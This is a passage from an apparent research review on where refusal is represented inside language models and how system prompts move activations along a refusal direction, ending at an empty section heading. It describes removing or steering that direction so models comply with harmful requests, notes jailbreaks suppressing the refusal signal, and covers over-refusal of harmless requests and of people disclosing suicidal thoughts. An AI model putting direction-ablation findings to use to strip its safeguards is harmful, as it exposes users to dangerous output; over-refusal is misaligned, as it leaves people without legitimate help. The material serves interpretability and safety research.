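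Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the earlier token. They report that in Llama 2 its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only about 0.1. The low similarity alone is weak evidence that the two directions represent different things, because a model could encode the same information differently at different tokens. Steering along either direction also makes a model refuse harmless requests, so those refusals can't be used to distinguish the two.

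Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model instead whether a request could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". They took this to mean that the refusal direction had not altered the model's judgment of the request.

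The cake example is weak evidence for that, because the refusal direction might simply promote the word "No". A reader of the blog post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* raised the related objection that a true refusal would have been to decline the question. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting words that usually express refusal. Their bomb example is more informative, because adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that represented harm would have pushed it towards "Certainly".

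Evidence from other settings supports the same conclusion. Sarvam-30B, a model for Indian languages, refuses harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in English. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that its harm direction was still almost the same across languages, with a similarity of about 0.9 in the middle of the network. Zhao and colleagues found that for jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal sometimes stayed high. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that couples the harm and refusal directions to make them harder to separate.

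### Which requests to compare

All this makes the usual recipe for a refusal direction look ambiguous. As a simplification, suppose that an activation is a baseline plus a vector a if the request is harmful, plus a vector b if the model is about to refuse. Different pairs of averages then give different directions:

- refused harmful requests minus answered harmless ones: a + b
- refused harmful requests minus answered harmful ones: b
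- refused harmless requests minus answered harmless ones: b

Arditi and colleagues in effect used the first comparison, since they had filtered out requests that the model seemed likely to get wrong. If a and b have length 1 and are at right angles, the resulting unit vector is (a + b)/√2. A system prompt that moves activations by 2a then shifts the projection onto this vector by 1.41, and so does one that moves them by 2b. The projection therefore cannot distinguish the first prompt, which only makes requests look more harmful at that point in the network, from the second, which moves the model toward refusing.

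The mixture also affects the results for the 11 categories, because those directions came from the same kind of comparison. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions may vary by type of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Some of the differences between categories may therefore be in a, not b. A similar mixture would explain a result in *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, where directions from late in pretraining, before the model had learned to be a chat assistant, had a modest steering effect on the finished model, while directions from later stages of training worked much better.

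In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) use the second comparison. They subtract the average activation on harmful requests the model answered from the average on harmful requests it refused, which cancels most of what the two sets have in common. For each new request, they compute the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and this direction at every layer, then average the results. If the average is above zero, they steer the model toward a refusal that also suggests a safe alternative.

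In a comparison of such triggers, the ALTSTEER signal separated mathematics problems from harmful requests more consistently than two alternatives. A threshold at a single layer flagged many of the mathematics problems, and a trigger based on Zhao and colleagues' harm signal missed many of the harmful requests. For this test, Kwon and colleagues describe building both the ALTSTEER signal and the harm signal from the same harmful set and the same harmless set, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether refused-minus-answered directions are better.

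Those directions also have practical problems. The harmful requests that a model answers are probably milder or more ambiguous than the ones it refuses, so some of a remains after the subtraction. A model may also answer very few harmful requests. For Llama 3 8B, JailbreakBench would supply only five. Borderline requests, which a model refuses about half the time, would give larger and better-matched groups.

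### Nonlinear structure and repeated signals

The directions discussed so far are all straight lines. Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* that refusal is nonlinear. They recorded activations for harmful and harmless requests in six small models from the Llama, Qwen and Bloom families and compressed them with three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the straight-line directions along which the data vary most. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, can bend the space to keep neighboring points together. They scored the separation between the two groups on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very distinct clusters. The best scores were −0.40 to −0.51 with PCA and −0.65 to −0.89 with UMAP.

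This doesn't show that refusal is nonlinear. UMAP is good at producing compact clusters, so a better score may reflect the method more than the model. PCA finds the directions of largest variation in the data, whatever the cause, and doesn't use the labels that mark which requests are harmful. A difference-in-means direction does use those labels, and could separate the groups much better while still being linear. The study also compares harmful with harmless requests rather than refused with answered ones, and Hildebrandt and colleagues did not intervene on the activations to see whether refusals changed.

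Two of their observations still matter for a forecast. Harmful requests split into smaller clusters at some layers, which fits the evidence for category-specific directions. The best layer for PCA also varied widely, from layers 1 of 24 and 4 of 28 in the Qwen models to layers 12 of 16 and 24 of 28 in the Llama models. A separation that appears after one layer probably reflects vocabulary more than a decision to refuse, so the layer where harmful and harmless requests look most different is not necessarily the one to measure.

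The refusal directions found at different layers also seem to be versions of the same signal. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated difference-in-means directions from several layers together and got no better results than with one, although combining their independent directions did help. Models may have backup refusal features too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which stay inactive until someone suppresses earlier refusal features.

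Redundancy complicates ablation, because a model may keep refusing after an experimenter removes something it normally relies on, but it mostly helps measurement. If several layers carry the signal, averaging their projections reduces the noise from any one layer, and a single forward pass provides all the projections. But an equal average, like the one in ALTSTEER, can dilute a good layer with poor ones. Chang and colleagues' results depended heavily on the layer and token, so it would be better to choose or weight the layers using system prompts with known refusal rates.

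### One projection or several?

Once a forward pass has produced the activations, projecting them onto another direction takes very little extra compute. But each added projection needs its own weight, and learning more weights requires more system prompts with measured refusal rates. With only 20 such prompts, a model with five overlapping projections could easily fit noise. A second direction should therefore address a specific weakness of the first.

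One projection is a reasonable start for comparing system prompts that differ mainly in how strictly they treat dangerous requests. Many kinds of refusal share a large component, and steering along different directions has similar effects on how often a model refuses. A five-dimensional cone justifies measuring five projections only if ordinary prompts move activations along its dimensions separately.

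A single direction computed from safety refusals is more likely to fail when a system prompt limits the assistant to certain topics or tells it to admit when it doesn't know something. The first remedy to try is a direction computed from a mixed set of refusals, which keeps the forecast to one number. If the errors for safety and non-safety requests still differ, a second projection for non-safety requests is worth the extra weight. A harmfulness projection at the last token of the request would help with system prompts that change how dangerous a request appears without changing the decision, or the reverse. Persona directions may also help, since *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) places refusal downstream of the character the model adopts.

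Whether any of these additions improves a forecast depends on how system prompts actually move activations.

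## How do system prompts move activations along the refusal direction?

*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin et al., 2024) provides the first direct evidence. It compares two explanations for why a few sentences about safety, placed before a request, make a model refuse more often. One is that models fail to distinguish some harmful requests from harmless ones, and the safety prompt helps them do so. The other is that models already distinguish them but answer anyway, and the prompt increases their tendency to refuse. Under the first explanation, a safety prompt should move the activations for harmful and harmless requests further apart, while under the second it should move both toward refusal.

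### Three safety prompts in eight models

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "how to" questions with the same verb, one harmless and one harmful, such as how to construct a sturdy bridge and how to construct a false narrative. They dropped pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused, checked the rest by hand, and ended up with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests of almost equal average length. Matching the requests matters because a direction computed from badly matched ones can mostly reflect an irrelevant difference, as Chang and colleagues found with their harm direction.

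The eight chat models had seven billion parameters each, and extensive safety training was documented for only two, Llama 2 Chat and Code Llama. The researchers gave each model every request without a system prompt and with each of three safety prompts. The first was the official Llama 2 prompt, which prohibits harmful, unethical and illegal content, among other things. The second was only the first two sentences of that prompt, and the third was a lightly edited version of Mistral's official prompt. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each request under each condition. They used a safety classifier to judge responses to harmful requests and phrase matching to identify refusals of harmless ones.

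The results varied a lot by prompt and by model, as two of the models show:

| | No prompt | Llama 2 prompt | Mistral prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct v0.1: harmful requests it answered | 65% | 20% | 31% | 55% |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1: share of all responses to harmful requests | 52% | 2% | 5% | 23% |
| Llama 2 Chat: harmless requests it refused | 4% | 21% | 11% | 10% |
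| Llama 2 Chat: share of all responses to harmless requests | 2.7% | 5.6% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

Llama 2 Chat complied with none of the harmful requests even without a system prompt, so a safety prompt could not reduce its compliance any further. It refused more harmless requests under all three safety prompts.

The first and third rows are the main figures from Zheng and colleagues. They apparently count a request as a failure if any of its 20 responses failed, because the researchers' counts of individual responses, used for the other two rows, are much lower. With the short prompt, the share of requests that drew a harmful response from Mistral Instruct v0.1 fell only from 65% to 55%, but the share of responses that were harmful fell from 52% to 23%. The count by request is closer to what a persistent attacker would see, and the count by response is closer to what happens when each user asks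 once. Anyone forecasting a prompt's effect has to specify which of the two they are predicting.

### A direction fitted to observed refusals

To measure movement, Zheng and colleagues took the last input token's activation x at the model's final layer. They pooled the activations from all conditions and used PCA to reduce each one to a few numbers:

g(x) = Vᵀ(x − a)

Here a centers the data, and V contains the PCA components. They then fitted a logistic regression to the refusal rate they had observed for each request:

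log-odds of refusal = w · g(x) + b

The refusal direction here is the vector w, along which the fitted chance of refusal rises fastest. The plots use two PCA components and the later experiments use four, though the third and fourth contributed almost nothing.

A direction found by regression can differ considerably from the difference-in-means, which doesn't account for how widely activations scatter around the two averages. Suppose that refused and answered requests differ on average by 3 units on one axis and by 1 unit on another, but individual requests scatter three times as widely on the first axis. The difference-in-means is (3, 1), which lies mostly along the first axis. A regression gives less weight to the first axis because of its wider scatter. If the scatter is normal, the regression's direction is (1/3, 1), which lies mostly along the second axis. The cosine similarity between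 the two directions is only 0.6.

The two methods also use different labels. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, whereas Zheng and colleagues fitted their direction to the model's behavior with and without system prompts. Behavioral labels are better suited to forecasting, but collecting them took 16,000 sampled responses per model. Measuring at the final layer is also questionable, and Arditi and colleagues' selection rule excludes that layer.

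With no system prompt, a straight line already separated most harmful requests from harmless ones, and the safety prompts did not noticeably improve the separation. The prompts moved requests in similar directions, usually partly along w. This was clearest for harmful requests, but harmless ones also moved toward refusal, which is consistent with the extra over-refusals. The evidence therefore favors the second explanation, that safety prompts make models more likely to refuse.

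This result is partly circular, because the activations recorded under safety prompts helped determine w, and those prompts raised refusals. The regression would therefore tend to tilt w toward the direction in which the prompts moved activations, even if that movement had no effect on refusals. A cleaner design fixes the direction before looking at the added instructions. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) does this for messages that disclose suicidal thoughts. It uses a direction computed from generic harmful and harmless instructions to study whether clinician guidance changes a model's refusal representations.

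The evidence also comes largely from plots of two components, which capture between 23% and 55% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. Three prompts per model are enough to show which way activations tend to move, but far too few to establish how the number of refusals changes with the distance moved.

Zheng and colleagues then used the direction to improve the prompts. Without changing the model, they adjusted the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens so that harmful requests moved along w and harmless ones moved the opposite way. Starting from the Llama 2 prompt, this reduced average harmful compliance on AdvBench, a separate set of harmful instructions, from 10.3% to 1.4%. Refusals of new harmless requests fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. When they removed the part of the objective involving w, compliance on AdvBench stayed at 10.0%. So a prompt can, in principle, move the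 two kinds of request in opposite directions. It's unclear whether any written prompt can do the same, because the optimized numbers almost always remained closest to those for the original words.

In one variant, the researchers fitted w using only the Llama 2 prompt and then optimized the short prompt. Harmful compliance on another test set fell from 18.3% to 4.1%, compared with 2.3% when w was fitted using all three prompts. A direction fitted with one prompt can therefore be useful for another, although this was an easy case because the short prompt is an excerpt from the Llama 2 prompt.

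### More refusals or better discrimination?

Gupta and Tanwisuth examined a similar question with many more system prompts, using only the models' behavior. Each of their eight prompt families puts a different priority first:

- answering directly
- refusing unsafe requests
- clarifying ambiguous requests
- relying on evidence
- following higher-priority instructions
- treating quoted or retrieved text as untrusted
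- giving safe, limited help
- transforming or classifying text without obeying it

Each family of system prompts had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. A vague refusal prompt might only instruct the model to be "safety-first". An explicit one describes which requests to refuse, and a prompt at the third level also explains what to do in doubtful cases, such as asking a question.

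The ten open-weight models in the study received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. For each combination of model, family and clarity, Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated discriminability (d′) and the criterion (c). They then estimated how much each factor mattered using partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation left over by the other factors that this factor explains:

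| Factor | Criterion (c) | Discriminability (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Clarity | 0.188 | 0.014 |
| Model | 0.942 | 0.914 |

The average criterion was 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the overall average, that difference would raise the refusal rate from about 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones. Clearer prompts also made refusal more likely, lowering the criterion from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a fallback, while d′ hardly changed.

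Prompt family had some effect on discriminability. Average d′ was 2.46 under answer-first prompts and 2.25 under evidence-first prompts, but the direction of such differences varied between models. The model itself had a very large effect, so a forecast needs separate calibration for each model, even if prompts work in the same general way in all of them.

The evidence is limited for the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each on only 28–30 requests from XSTest. The set that all 13 models shared had eight unsafe requests, so each counts for an eighth of the refusal rate on unsafe requests. The main result doesn't depend on the frontier models, because the gap between the criterion (0.360) and discriminability (0.063) was wider among the ten open-weight models alone. But the frontier results are too imprecise to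 establish how far system prompts change discriminability in the strongest models.

Gupta and Tanwisuth left the condition with no system prompt out of their statistical models, so these figures compare system prompts with each other and don't directly measure the effect of adding a prompt where there was none. Using six-way labels, they also found that prompts change how often language models ask questions or offer limited help, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

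### What an equal shift would do

A simple model can connect the movements that Zheng and colleagues observed with the changes in criterion that Gupta and Tanwisuth measured. It is an illustration, and neither study tested it. Suppose that the projections of harmful requests follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁, and those of harmless requests follow one with mean μ₀. Both have the same spread σ (the standard deviation), and the model refuses whenever the projection exceeds a threshold t. Let Φ turn a position on the bell curve back into a rate, so that 1 becomes 84% and −2 becomes 2%. The refusal rates are then:

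- unsafe requests: H = Φ((μ₁ − t) / σ)
- safe requests: F = Φ((μ₀ − t) / σ)

Putting these into the definitions of d′ and c gives:

- d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ
- c = [t − (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2] / σ

If a system prompt adds the same amount δ to every projection, both means rise by δ. The gap between them stays the same, so d′ does not change, and c falls by δ/σ.

For example, suppose the mean projection is 3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, the spread is 1 and the threshold is 2. The model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, so d′ is 3 and c is 0.5. A system prompt that adds 0.5 to every projection raises the means to 3.5 and 0.5. The model now refuses 93% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones, so d′ is still 3 but c has fallen to 0.

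An equal shift would therefore produce the main pattern in Gupta and Tanwisuth, a clear change in c with little change in d′. The pattern doesn't prove that such a shift occurred, because the refusal rates would be exactly the same if the system prompt instead lowered the threshold from 2 to 1.5 without moving any projection. Measuring activations can distinguish these two cases, but only an experiment that intervenes on the activations can show that their movement causes the refusals.

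Unequal shifts have different effects. Suppose a prompt raises the projections of harmful requests by 1 and leaves those of harmless requests unchanged. The average shift over the two groups is again 0.5, and c again falls to 0, but d′ rises to 4. The model refuses 98% of harmful requests and still only 2% of harmless ones. A developer would much prefer this prompt but couldn't identify it from the shift averaged over all requests.

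Separate averages for harmful and harmless requests can still miss changes in refusal rates. If a system prompt multiplied every projection by 1.5, the mean for harmless requests would stay at 0, but their spread would grow to 1.5 and their refusal rate would rise from 2% to 9%. A forecast should therefore also use the spread, which requires no extra forward passes because the existing ones already give a projection for each request.

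We can use the response counts from Zheng and colleagues to roughly check whether a real prompt acts like an equal shift. Using the same formulas, with Gupta and Tanwisuth's correction for rates of zero, we find that adding the Llama 2 prompt lowers c in all eight models. In Vicuna, c falls from about 0.4 to −0.4 while d′ stays at 4.7, as we would expect from an equal shift. In Mistral Instruct v0.1, c falls from 1.8 to 0.3, but d′ rises from 3.4 to 4.6.

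Four other models also show a rise in d′, and the two with extensive safety training show a slight fall. The rises are hard to interpret because none of the five models where d′ rose refused any harmless requests in tests without a system prompt. The true starting value of d′ could therefore be higher than the estimate, and the improvement smaller. The criterion result is more trustworthy, although it relies on a classifier for one set of requests and phrase matching for the other.

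There is better evidence for the S-shaped relation between a push and its effect on behavior. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist, while also steering it toward or away from that persona. They modelled the log-odds of a matching answer as a sum:

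log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

In this formula, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The researchers estimated the other four quantities from data. A given steering strength adds the same amount to the log-odds regardless of the number of examples. Its effect on the probability is large near 50% and small near 0% or 100%, much as in the threshold model. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

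However, these experiments used examples of a persona instead of safety instructions, and the formula describes averages, not individual questions. Bigelow and colleagues found that very strong steering broke the pattern, and that steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The result makes an S-shaped curve a sensible first choice for refusals, but it doesn't determine the curve's slope or midpoint.

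### Does a system prompt act like one added vector?

If a system prompt added the same vector v to the last-token activation of every request, every projection onto the refusal direction u would change by the same amount, v · u. But the vector might depend on the request, or vary from token to token within a response.

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested the first possibility with task instructions. They showed three language models the same texts after different prompts, such as one asking about a text's topic and another asking about its emotion. They did the same with images in three vision-language models. They then looked for a rule to convert the last-token activations under one prompt into those under the other. The simplest rule added a constant vector. More flexible rules also rotated and rescaled the activations, and an affine rule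 could mix their entries in any linear way.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested each rule by using it to convert the activation under the first prompt, replacing the original activation with the result, and letting the model continue. Adding a constant vector was enough to move answers toward those the second prompt produced, and combining this with rotation and rescaling explained much of the change in activations. But the affine rule was the first to come close to recovering how the second prompt organized the texts, and it also moved the answers closer to the second prompt's.

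The difference between these rules is important for a forecast. If a prompt changes x to Mx + v, where M is a matrix, the shift along u is

u · v + u · (Mx − x)

The first term is the same for every request, but the second depends on x. A constant vector may be a better approximation for safety prompts, because they don't give the model a new question to answer about each text and it has less to reorganize. This is a guess, because Cheng and Kriegeskorte studied only changes of task.

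In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) looked at how an instruction's effect on activations varies between tokens. They took a response that a model had written under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and ran it through the model again without the instruction. They then subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get the instruction's effect on each token. If prompting were the same as constant steering, these differences would all have the same direction and size.

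In Llama-3.2-3B, the size of the instruction's effect varied widely between tokens. It was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could have become more or less sycophantic, and almost zero at many other tokens. When Heyman and Vandeputte added one constant vector at a single layer, the activations there ended up further from the prompted ones than they were without steering. Later layers partly corrected this. Constant steering can therefore produce behavior similar to a prompt's without closely reproducing the prompt's effect on activations.

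Letting the strength vary by token improved single-layer steering. At a fixed level of coherence, it raised the score for expressing a persona from 79 to 91 in Llama-3.2-3B. With vectors at every layer, however, constant steering scored 99, leaving no room for improvement. A single direction worked less well for formatting instructions, and for several types, varying the strength along it barely reproduced the prompt's effect on activations. Heyman and Vandeputte did not test refusals, but system prompts contain many formatting instructions, and these will move activations in ways that a refusal direction mostly doesn't capture.

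Variation within the response matters less for a forecast if a refusal is largely determined by the time the model starts to write. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered OLMo 3 7B at only the last input token. In one example, the model began its response with "Sorry" and went on to refuse a request about making a dangerous drug. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, steering over a short span starting at that token kept most of the effect of steering throughout the response, with less damage to general ability. These results provide some support for the idea that refusal is largely determined early, and so for measuring at the last token before the response.

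Zhu and Zhu also proved that an added vector can sometimes replace a prompt token exactly. The proof concerns a single attention head, which outputs a weighted average:

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from token j, and aⱼ is its weight. A new prompt token adds one term to each sum. Suppose the existing tokens have weights 2 and 1 and values 0 and 3, and the prompt token has weight 1 and value 5. The output is (0 + 3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Without the prompt token, steering the second token to weight 2 and value 4 gives the same output, (0 + 8) / 4 = 2. The theorem shows that a suitable steering vector exists as long as some change to the steered token's activation can alter its weight without altering its value.

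This is a much weaker claim than that a system prompt equals one vector. The theorem covers a single layer and holds the rest of the context fixed, but in a real model each layer's output changes the next layer's input. The vector also depends on the prompt, the request and the token attending to the prompt. As that token's activation changes, the match can become inexact, with an error at most proportional to the distance from the cases where the match is exact. The main theorem also places the prompt token after the request, while a system prompt comes before it. Zhu and Zhu note that the analogous comparison for a system prompt would steer the first token of the request.

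Longer prompts are harder to match with one vector, because each additional token can add constraints that leave fewer activations for which the match is exact. When Zhu and Zhu tested OLMo 3 7B with its full attention calculation, errors tended to grow as they added prompt tokens. Their prompts were much shorter than a chat assistant's typical system prompt.

Different wordings of the same instruction can also affect activations differently. In the sycophancy experiment, Heyman and Vandeputte compared several instructions that asked for the same trait. From layer 10 onward, the instructions' effects differed more from each other than one instruction's effect differed from the researchers' best imitation of it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering vectors computed from the same data with seven types of prompt had cosine similarities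 with each other ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, but similar average effects on behavior.

Two system prompts might raise refusals equally while moving activations by different amounts along the refusal direction u, so a forecast calibrated on one style of prompt could be wrong for another. The calibration set should include varied wordings of the same safety instruction. If these wordings produce the same refusal rate but different shifts along u, then u doesn't capture all of the prompts' effect on refusal.

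## Does that movement cause the change in refusals?

System prompts move activations along the refusal direction, but that movement may not be what changes refusals. In the threshold model, a prompt could have the same effect by lowering the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open what happens inside the model when a prompt shifts the criterion. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the projection and the prompt one at a time, holding the other fixed.

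### Two routes from prompt to refusal

When a cause changes an outcome by way of an intermediate quantity, that quantity mediates the effect. A system prompt could affect refusals by two routes:

- **through the projection:** system prompt → projection → refusal
- **around the projection:** system prompt → something else in the model → refusal

The "something else" could be a second direction, an effect at other tokens, or a change in how later layers respond to the same projection, such as a lower threshold.

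Suppose a system prompt raises the refusal rate from 20% to 60% and the average projection by 3 units. Researchers can add 3 units along the direction without the prompt, or keep the prompt and take the 3 units away. The two experiments should give these refusal rates:

| | Shift added, no prompt | Prompt kept, shift removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full mediation | 60% | 20% |
| Partial mediation | between 20% and 60% | between 20% and 60% |
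| No mediation | 20% | 60% |

The shift has to be the size the prompt produces, which may be much smaller than the shifts in the original causal tests.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also estimates mediation statistically, but for abstention, where a model declines to choose an answer, rather than safety refusal. Steering changed the log-odds of abstaining by −0.82. The estimated effect was −0.55 through changes in the model's confidence, −0.22 through changes in how it acted on its confidence, and −0.32 directly. These add up to −1.09 instead of −0.82 because the relation between these quantities and the outcome is nonlinear. It is therefore only approximately true that 67% of the effect came through changes in confidence, and any percentage attributed to the refusal direction would be approximate for the same reason.

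### A clinical protocol for suicidal disclosures

*Risk and Refusal* comes closest to running both experiments with realistic instructions. It concerns posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These people usually need support, so refusing to engage with them can be a safety failure. The researchers gave eight models 1,504 posts from a Reddit support forum, 1,500 from a collection called SH-Detection and 243 from X. The baseline prompt was a short instruction to reply with kindness, clarity and helpful information. The guided condition replaced it with a protocol developed with clinicians, which covered how to acknowledge distress, check on the person's safety and direct them to human help, with different instructions for three levels of concern.

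The study counted both explicit and indirect refusals. Indirect refusals included responses that only referred the person elsewhere or offered generic sympathy that ignored what they had written. At baseline, Phi-4-mini refused 21.5% of the Reddit posts and Llama-3.1-8B refused 12.9%, while the other six models refused less than 4%. The researchers therefore ran their interventions only on Phi and Llama.

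They computed the refusal direction from 255 harmful and 255 harmless generic instructions, after removing five harmful ones that mentioned suicide or self-harm. The direction still predicted which posts the models would refuse. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a random refused post has a higher projection than a random post the model engaged with (0.5 is guessing). For explicit refusals, AUROC was 0.73–0.90 in Phi and 0.88–0.93 in Llama, depending on the collection. Counting indirect refusals too lowered these ranges to 0.68–0.77 in Phi and 0.84–0.89 in Llama. The protocol lowered the average projection by about 2 to 4 baseline standard deviations in Phi and 0.9 to 2.8 in Llama, depending on the layer and collection.

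The researchers then applied this average drop to the models without the protocol, and added the same amount back when the protocol was in place. As a control, they made shifts of equal length in a random direction.

For these tests, they combined all the posts that a model had refused at baseline with an equal number that it had engaged with. When they ran Phi again on its Reddit set with nothing changed, it refused only 35.3% of the posts, not 50%. Many refusals are evidently unstable from run to run. The researchers measured the effects of their interventions against the rerun, so this instability doesn't count as an effect. The results for the Reddit posts were:

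| | Phi-4-mini, all refusals | Llama-3.1-8B, all refusals | Llama-3.1-8B, explicit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35.3% | 34.0% | 18.6% |
| Baseline, drop imposed | 15.2% | 14.9% | 6.2% |
| Baseline, random shift | 32.8% | 31.7% | 7.7% |
| Protocol | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Protocol, drop reversed | 10.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Protocol, random shift | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

In Phi, both experiments suggest that the drop in the projection causes a substantial part of the reduction in refusals, but there is no single correct figure for how much. The protocol reduced refusals by 33.6 percentage points. Imposing the drop reproduced 60% of that reduction, and reversing it undid 26%. In log-odds, the figures are 32% and 55%. The order switches because the same change in log-odds moves the refusal rate much more when the rate starts at 35% than when it starts at 2%.

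The results for the other two collections are harder to interpret. On SH-Detection, the protocol lowered Phi's refusals from 37.4% to 18.5%, but reversing the drop in projection raised them to 47.0%, well above the baseline. The same thing happened with the posts from X (39.9%, 21.7% and 52.9%). Perhaps the protocol also pushes Phi toward refusal by another route, which the lower projection normally outweighs. The intervention may also have been too strong, because the researchers measured the drop at the last token of the prompt but applied the shift at every token. The protocol also differed between collections, since it stated a risk level for each Reddit post based on an automatic classification, while for the others the model had to choose the level itself.

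The experiment applied the same average shift to every post in a collection, so it can't show whether the posts whose projections fell most under the protocol were also the ones the model stopped refusing. Chang and colleagues matched individual values, but for differences between models rather than between prompts.

### Why the random shift matters

Pushing activations far enough in almost any direction can disturb a model's output, which may stop it from producing its standard refusal. A random shift of the same length as the shift along the refusal direction shows how much of the change comes from disturbance alone. In Llama, the random shift reduced explicit refusals of Reddit posts to 7.7%, and the shift along the refusal direction reduced them to 6.2%. Because the two results are so close, the drop to 6.2% is not strong evidence of mediation.

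The researchers describe the two shifts as having comparable effects in Llama, but this is true only of explicit refusals. When indirect refusals are included, the random shift left the rate at 31.7%, while the shift along the refusal direction lowered it to 14.9%. The random shift seems to have replaced explicit refusals with indirect ones, while the shift along the refusal direction made the model engage more often. The same pattern is weaker in the other two collections.

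Llama's failure to start refusing again is also weaker evidence against mediation than it seems. Imposing the drop cut the odds of refusal to about a third. If reversing it had tripled the odds under the protocol, the refusal rate would have risen only from 0.5% to 1.5%, or from two posts to about six. When the researchers made a larger shift under the protocol, adding three quarters of the full difference-in-means, Llama refused between 23% and 70% of posts, depending on the collection. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect. The direction could still control refusal, but the protocol had apparently also reduced refusal in other ways, so much that undoing the measured drop made no difference.

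The evidence from Phi is weaker at layer 21. The researchers chose layer 16 for the first test partly because it predicted refusals of these posts, then repeated the test at layer 21, which they chose using only generic instructions. At layer 21, imposing the drop lowered refusals to 18.7%, but a random shift lowered them to 24.0%, so much of the effect was not specific to the refusal direction. Reversing the drop still raised refusals to 8.2%, compared with 2.0% for a random shift.

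### Response quality took another route

A judge model also checked each response for 29 faults, such as failing to notice signs of danger or giving inaccurate information about resources. On the Reddit posts used for the interventions, it flagged at least one fault in 44.7% of Phi's baseline responses and 2.9% of its responses under the protocol. When the researchers reversed the drop in the projection, refusals rose to 10.5%, but the flagged share was still only 3.7%. Imposing the drop without the protocol made Phi engage more often, but the flagged share rose to 57.4%. The change in projection therefore accounted for part of the protocol's effect on refusals and almost none of its improvement in response quality.

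Two prompts can produce similar refusal rates but very different rates of flagged responses. On the full set of Reddit posts, Llama refused 1.2% of the time when its instructions included only labels for the emotional risks detected in the post, and 1.4% when they included only the protocol. The judge flagged 71.8% of responses in the first case and 2.6% in the second, a difference that even a perfect forecast of refusal rates would not have shown.

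### System prompts that work without the direction

If the projection were the only route, a system prompt should have no effect on refusals once the direction is gone, because the projection would be zero with or without the prompt. Arditi and colleagues tested models in that condition on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. A classifier judged the share of requests with which each model complied:

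| Direction removed | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

In the Llama 2 models, the system prompt still prevented most compliance with harmful requests, so it must also affect refusals in a way that the projection doesn't block. The prompts' wording doesn't explain the difference between the Llama 2 and Qwen families, even though Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety rules and Qwen's says only that the model is a helpful assistant. When the researchers gave Llama 2's prompt to the altered Qwen models, compliance was still 75.5% in the 7B model and 78.0% in the 14B model.

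They also tried 12 system prompt conditions, from no prompt at all to detailed ethical instructions. Compliance averaged 30.0% in the altered Llama 2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points across the conditions. In Qwen 7B it averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. How much the system prompt still affects compliance after the projection therefore depends heavily on the model.

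The Qwen result could mean that safety prompts affect Qwen only through the refusal direction, or that they have little effect on Qwen at all. Distinguishing these would require testing the unaltered model with and without the safety prompt. The Llama 2 result doesn't show how much safety prompts affect an unaltered model outside the refusal direction, because removing the direction may activate backup refusal features. But it does show that we can't assume safety prompts work only through that direction in every model.

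### Words, tools and answer formats

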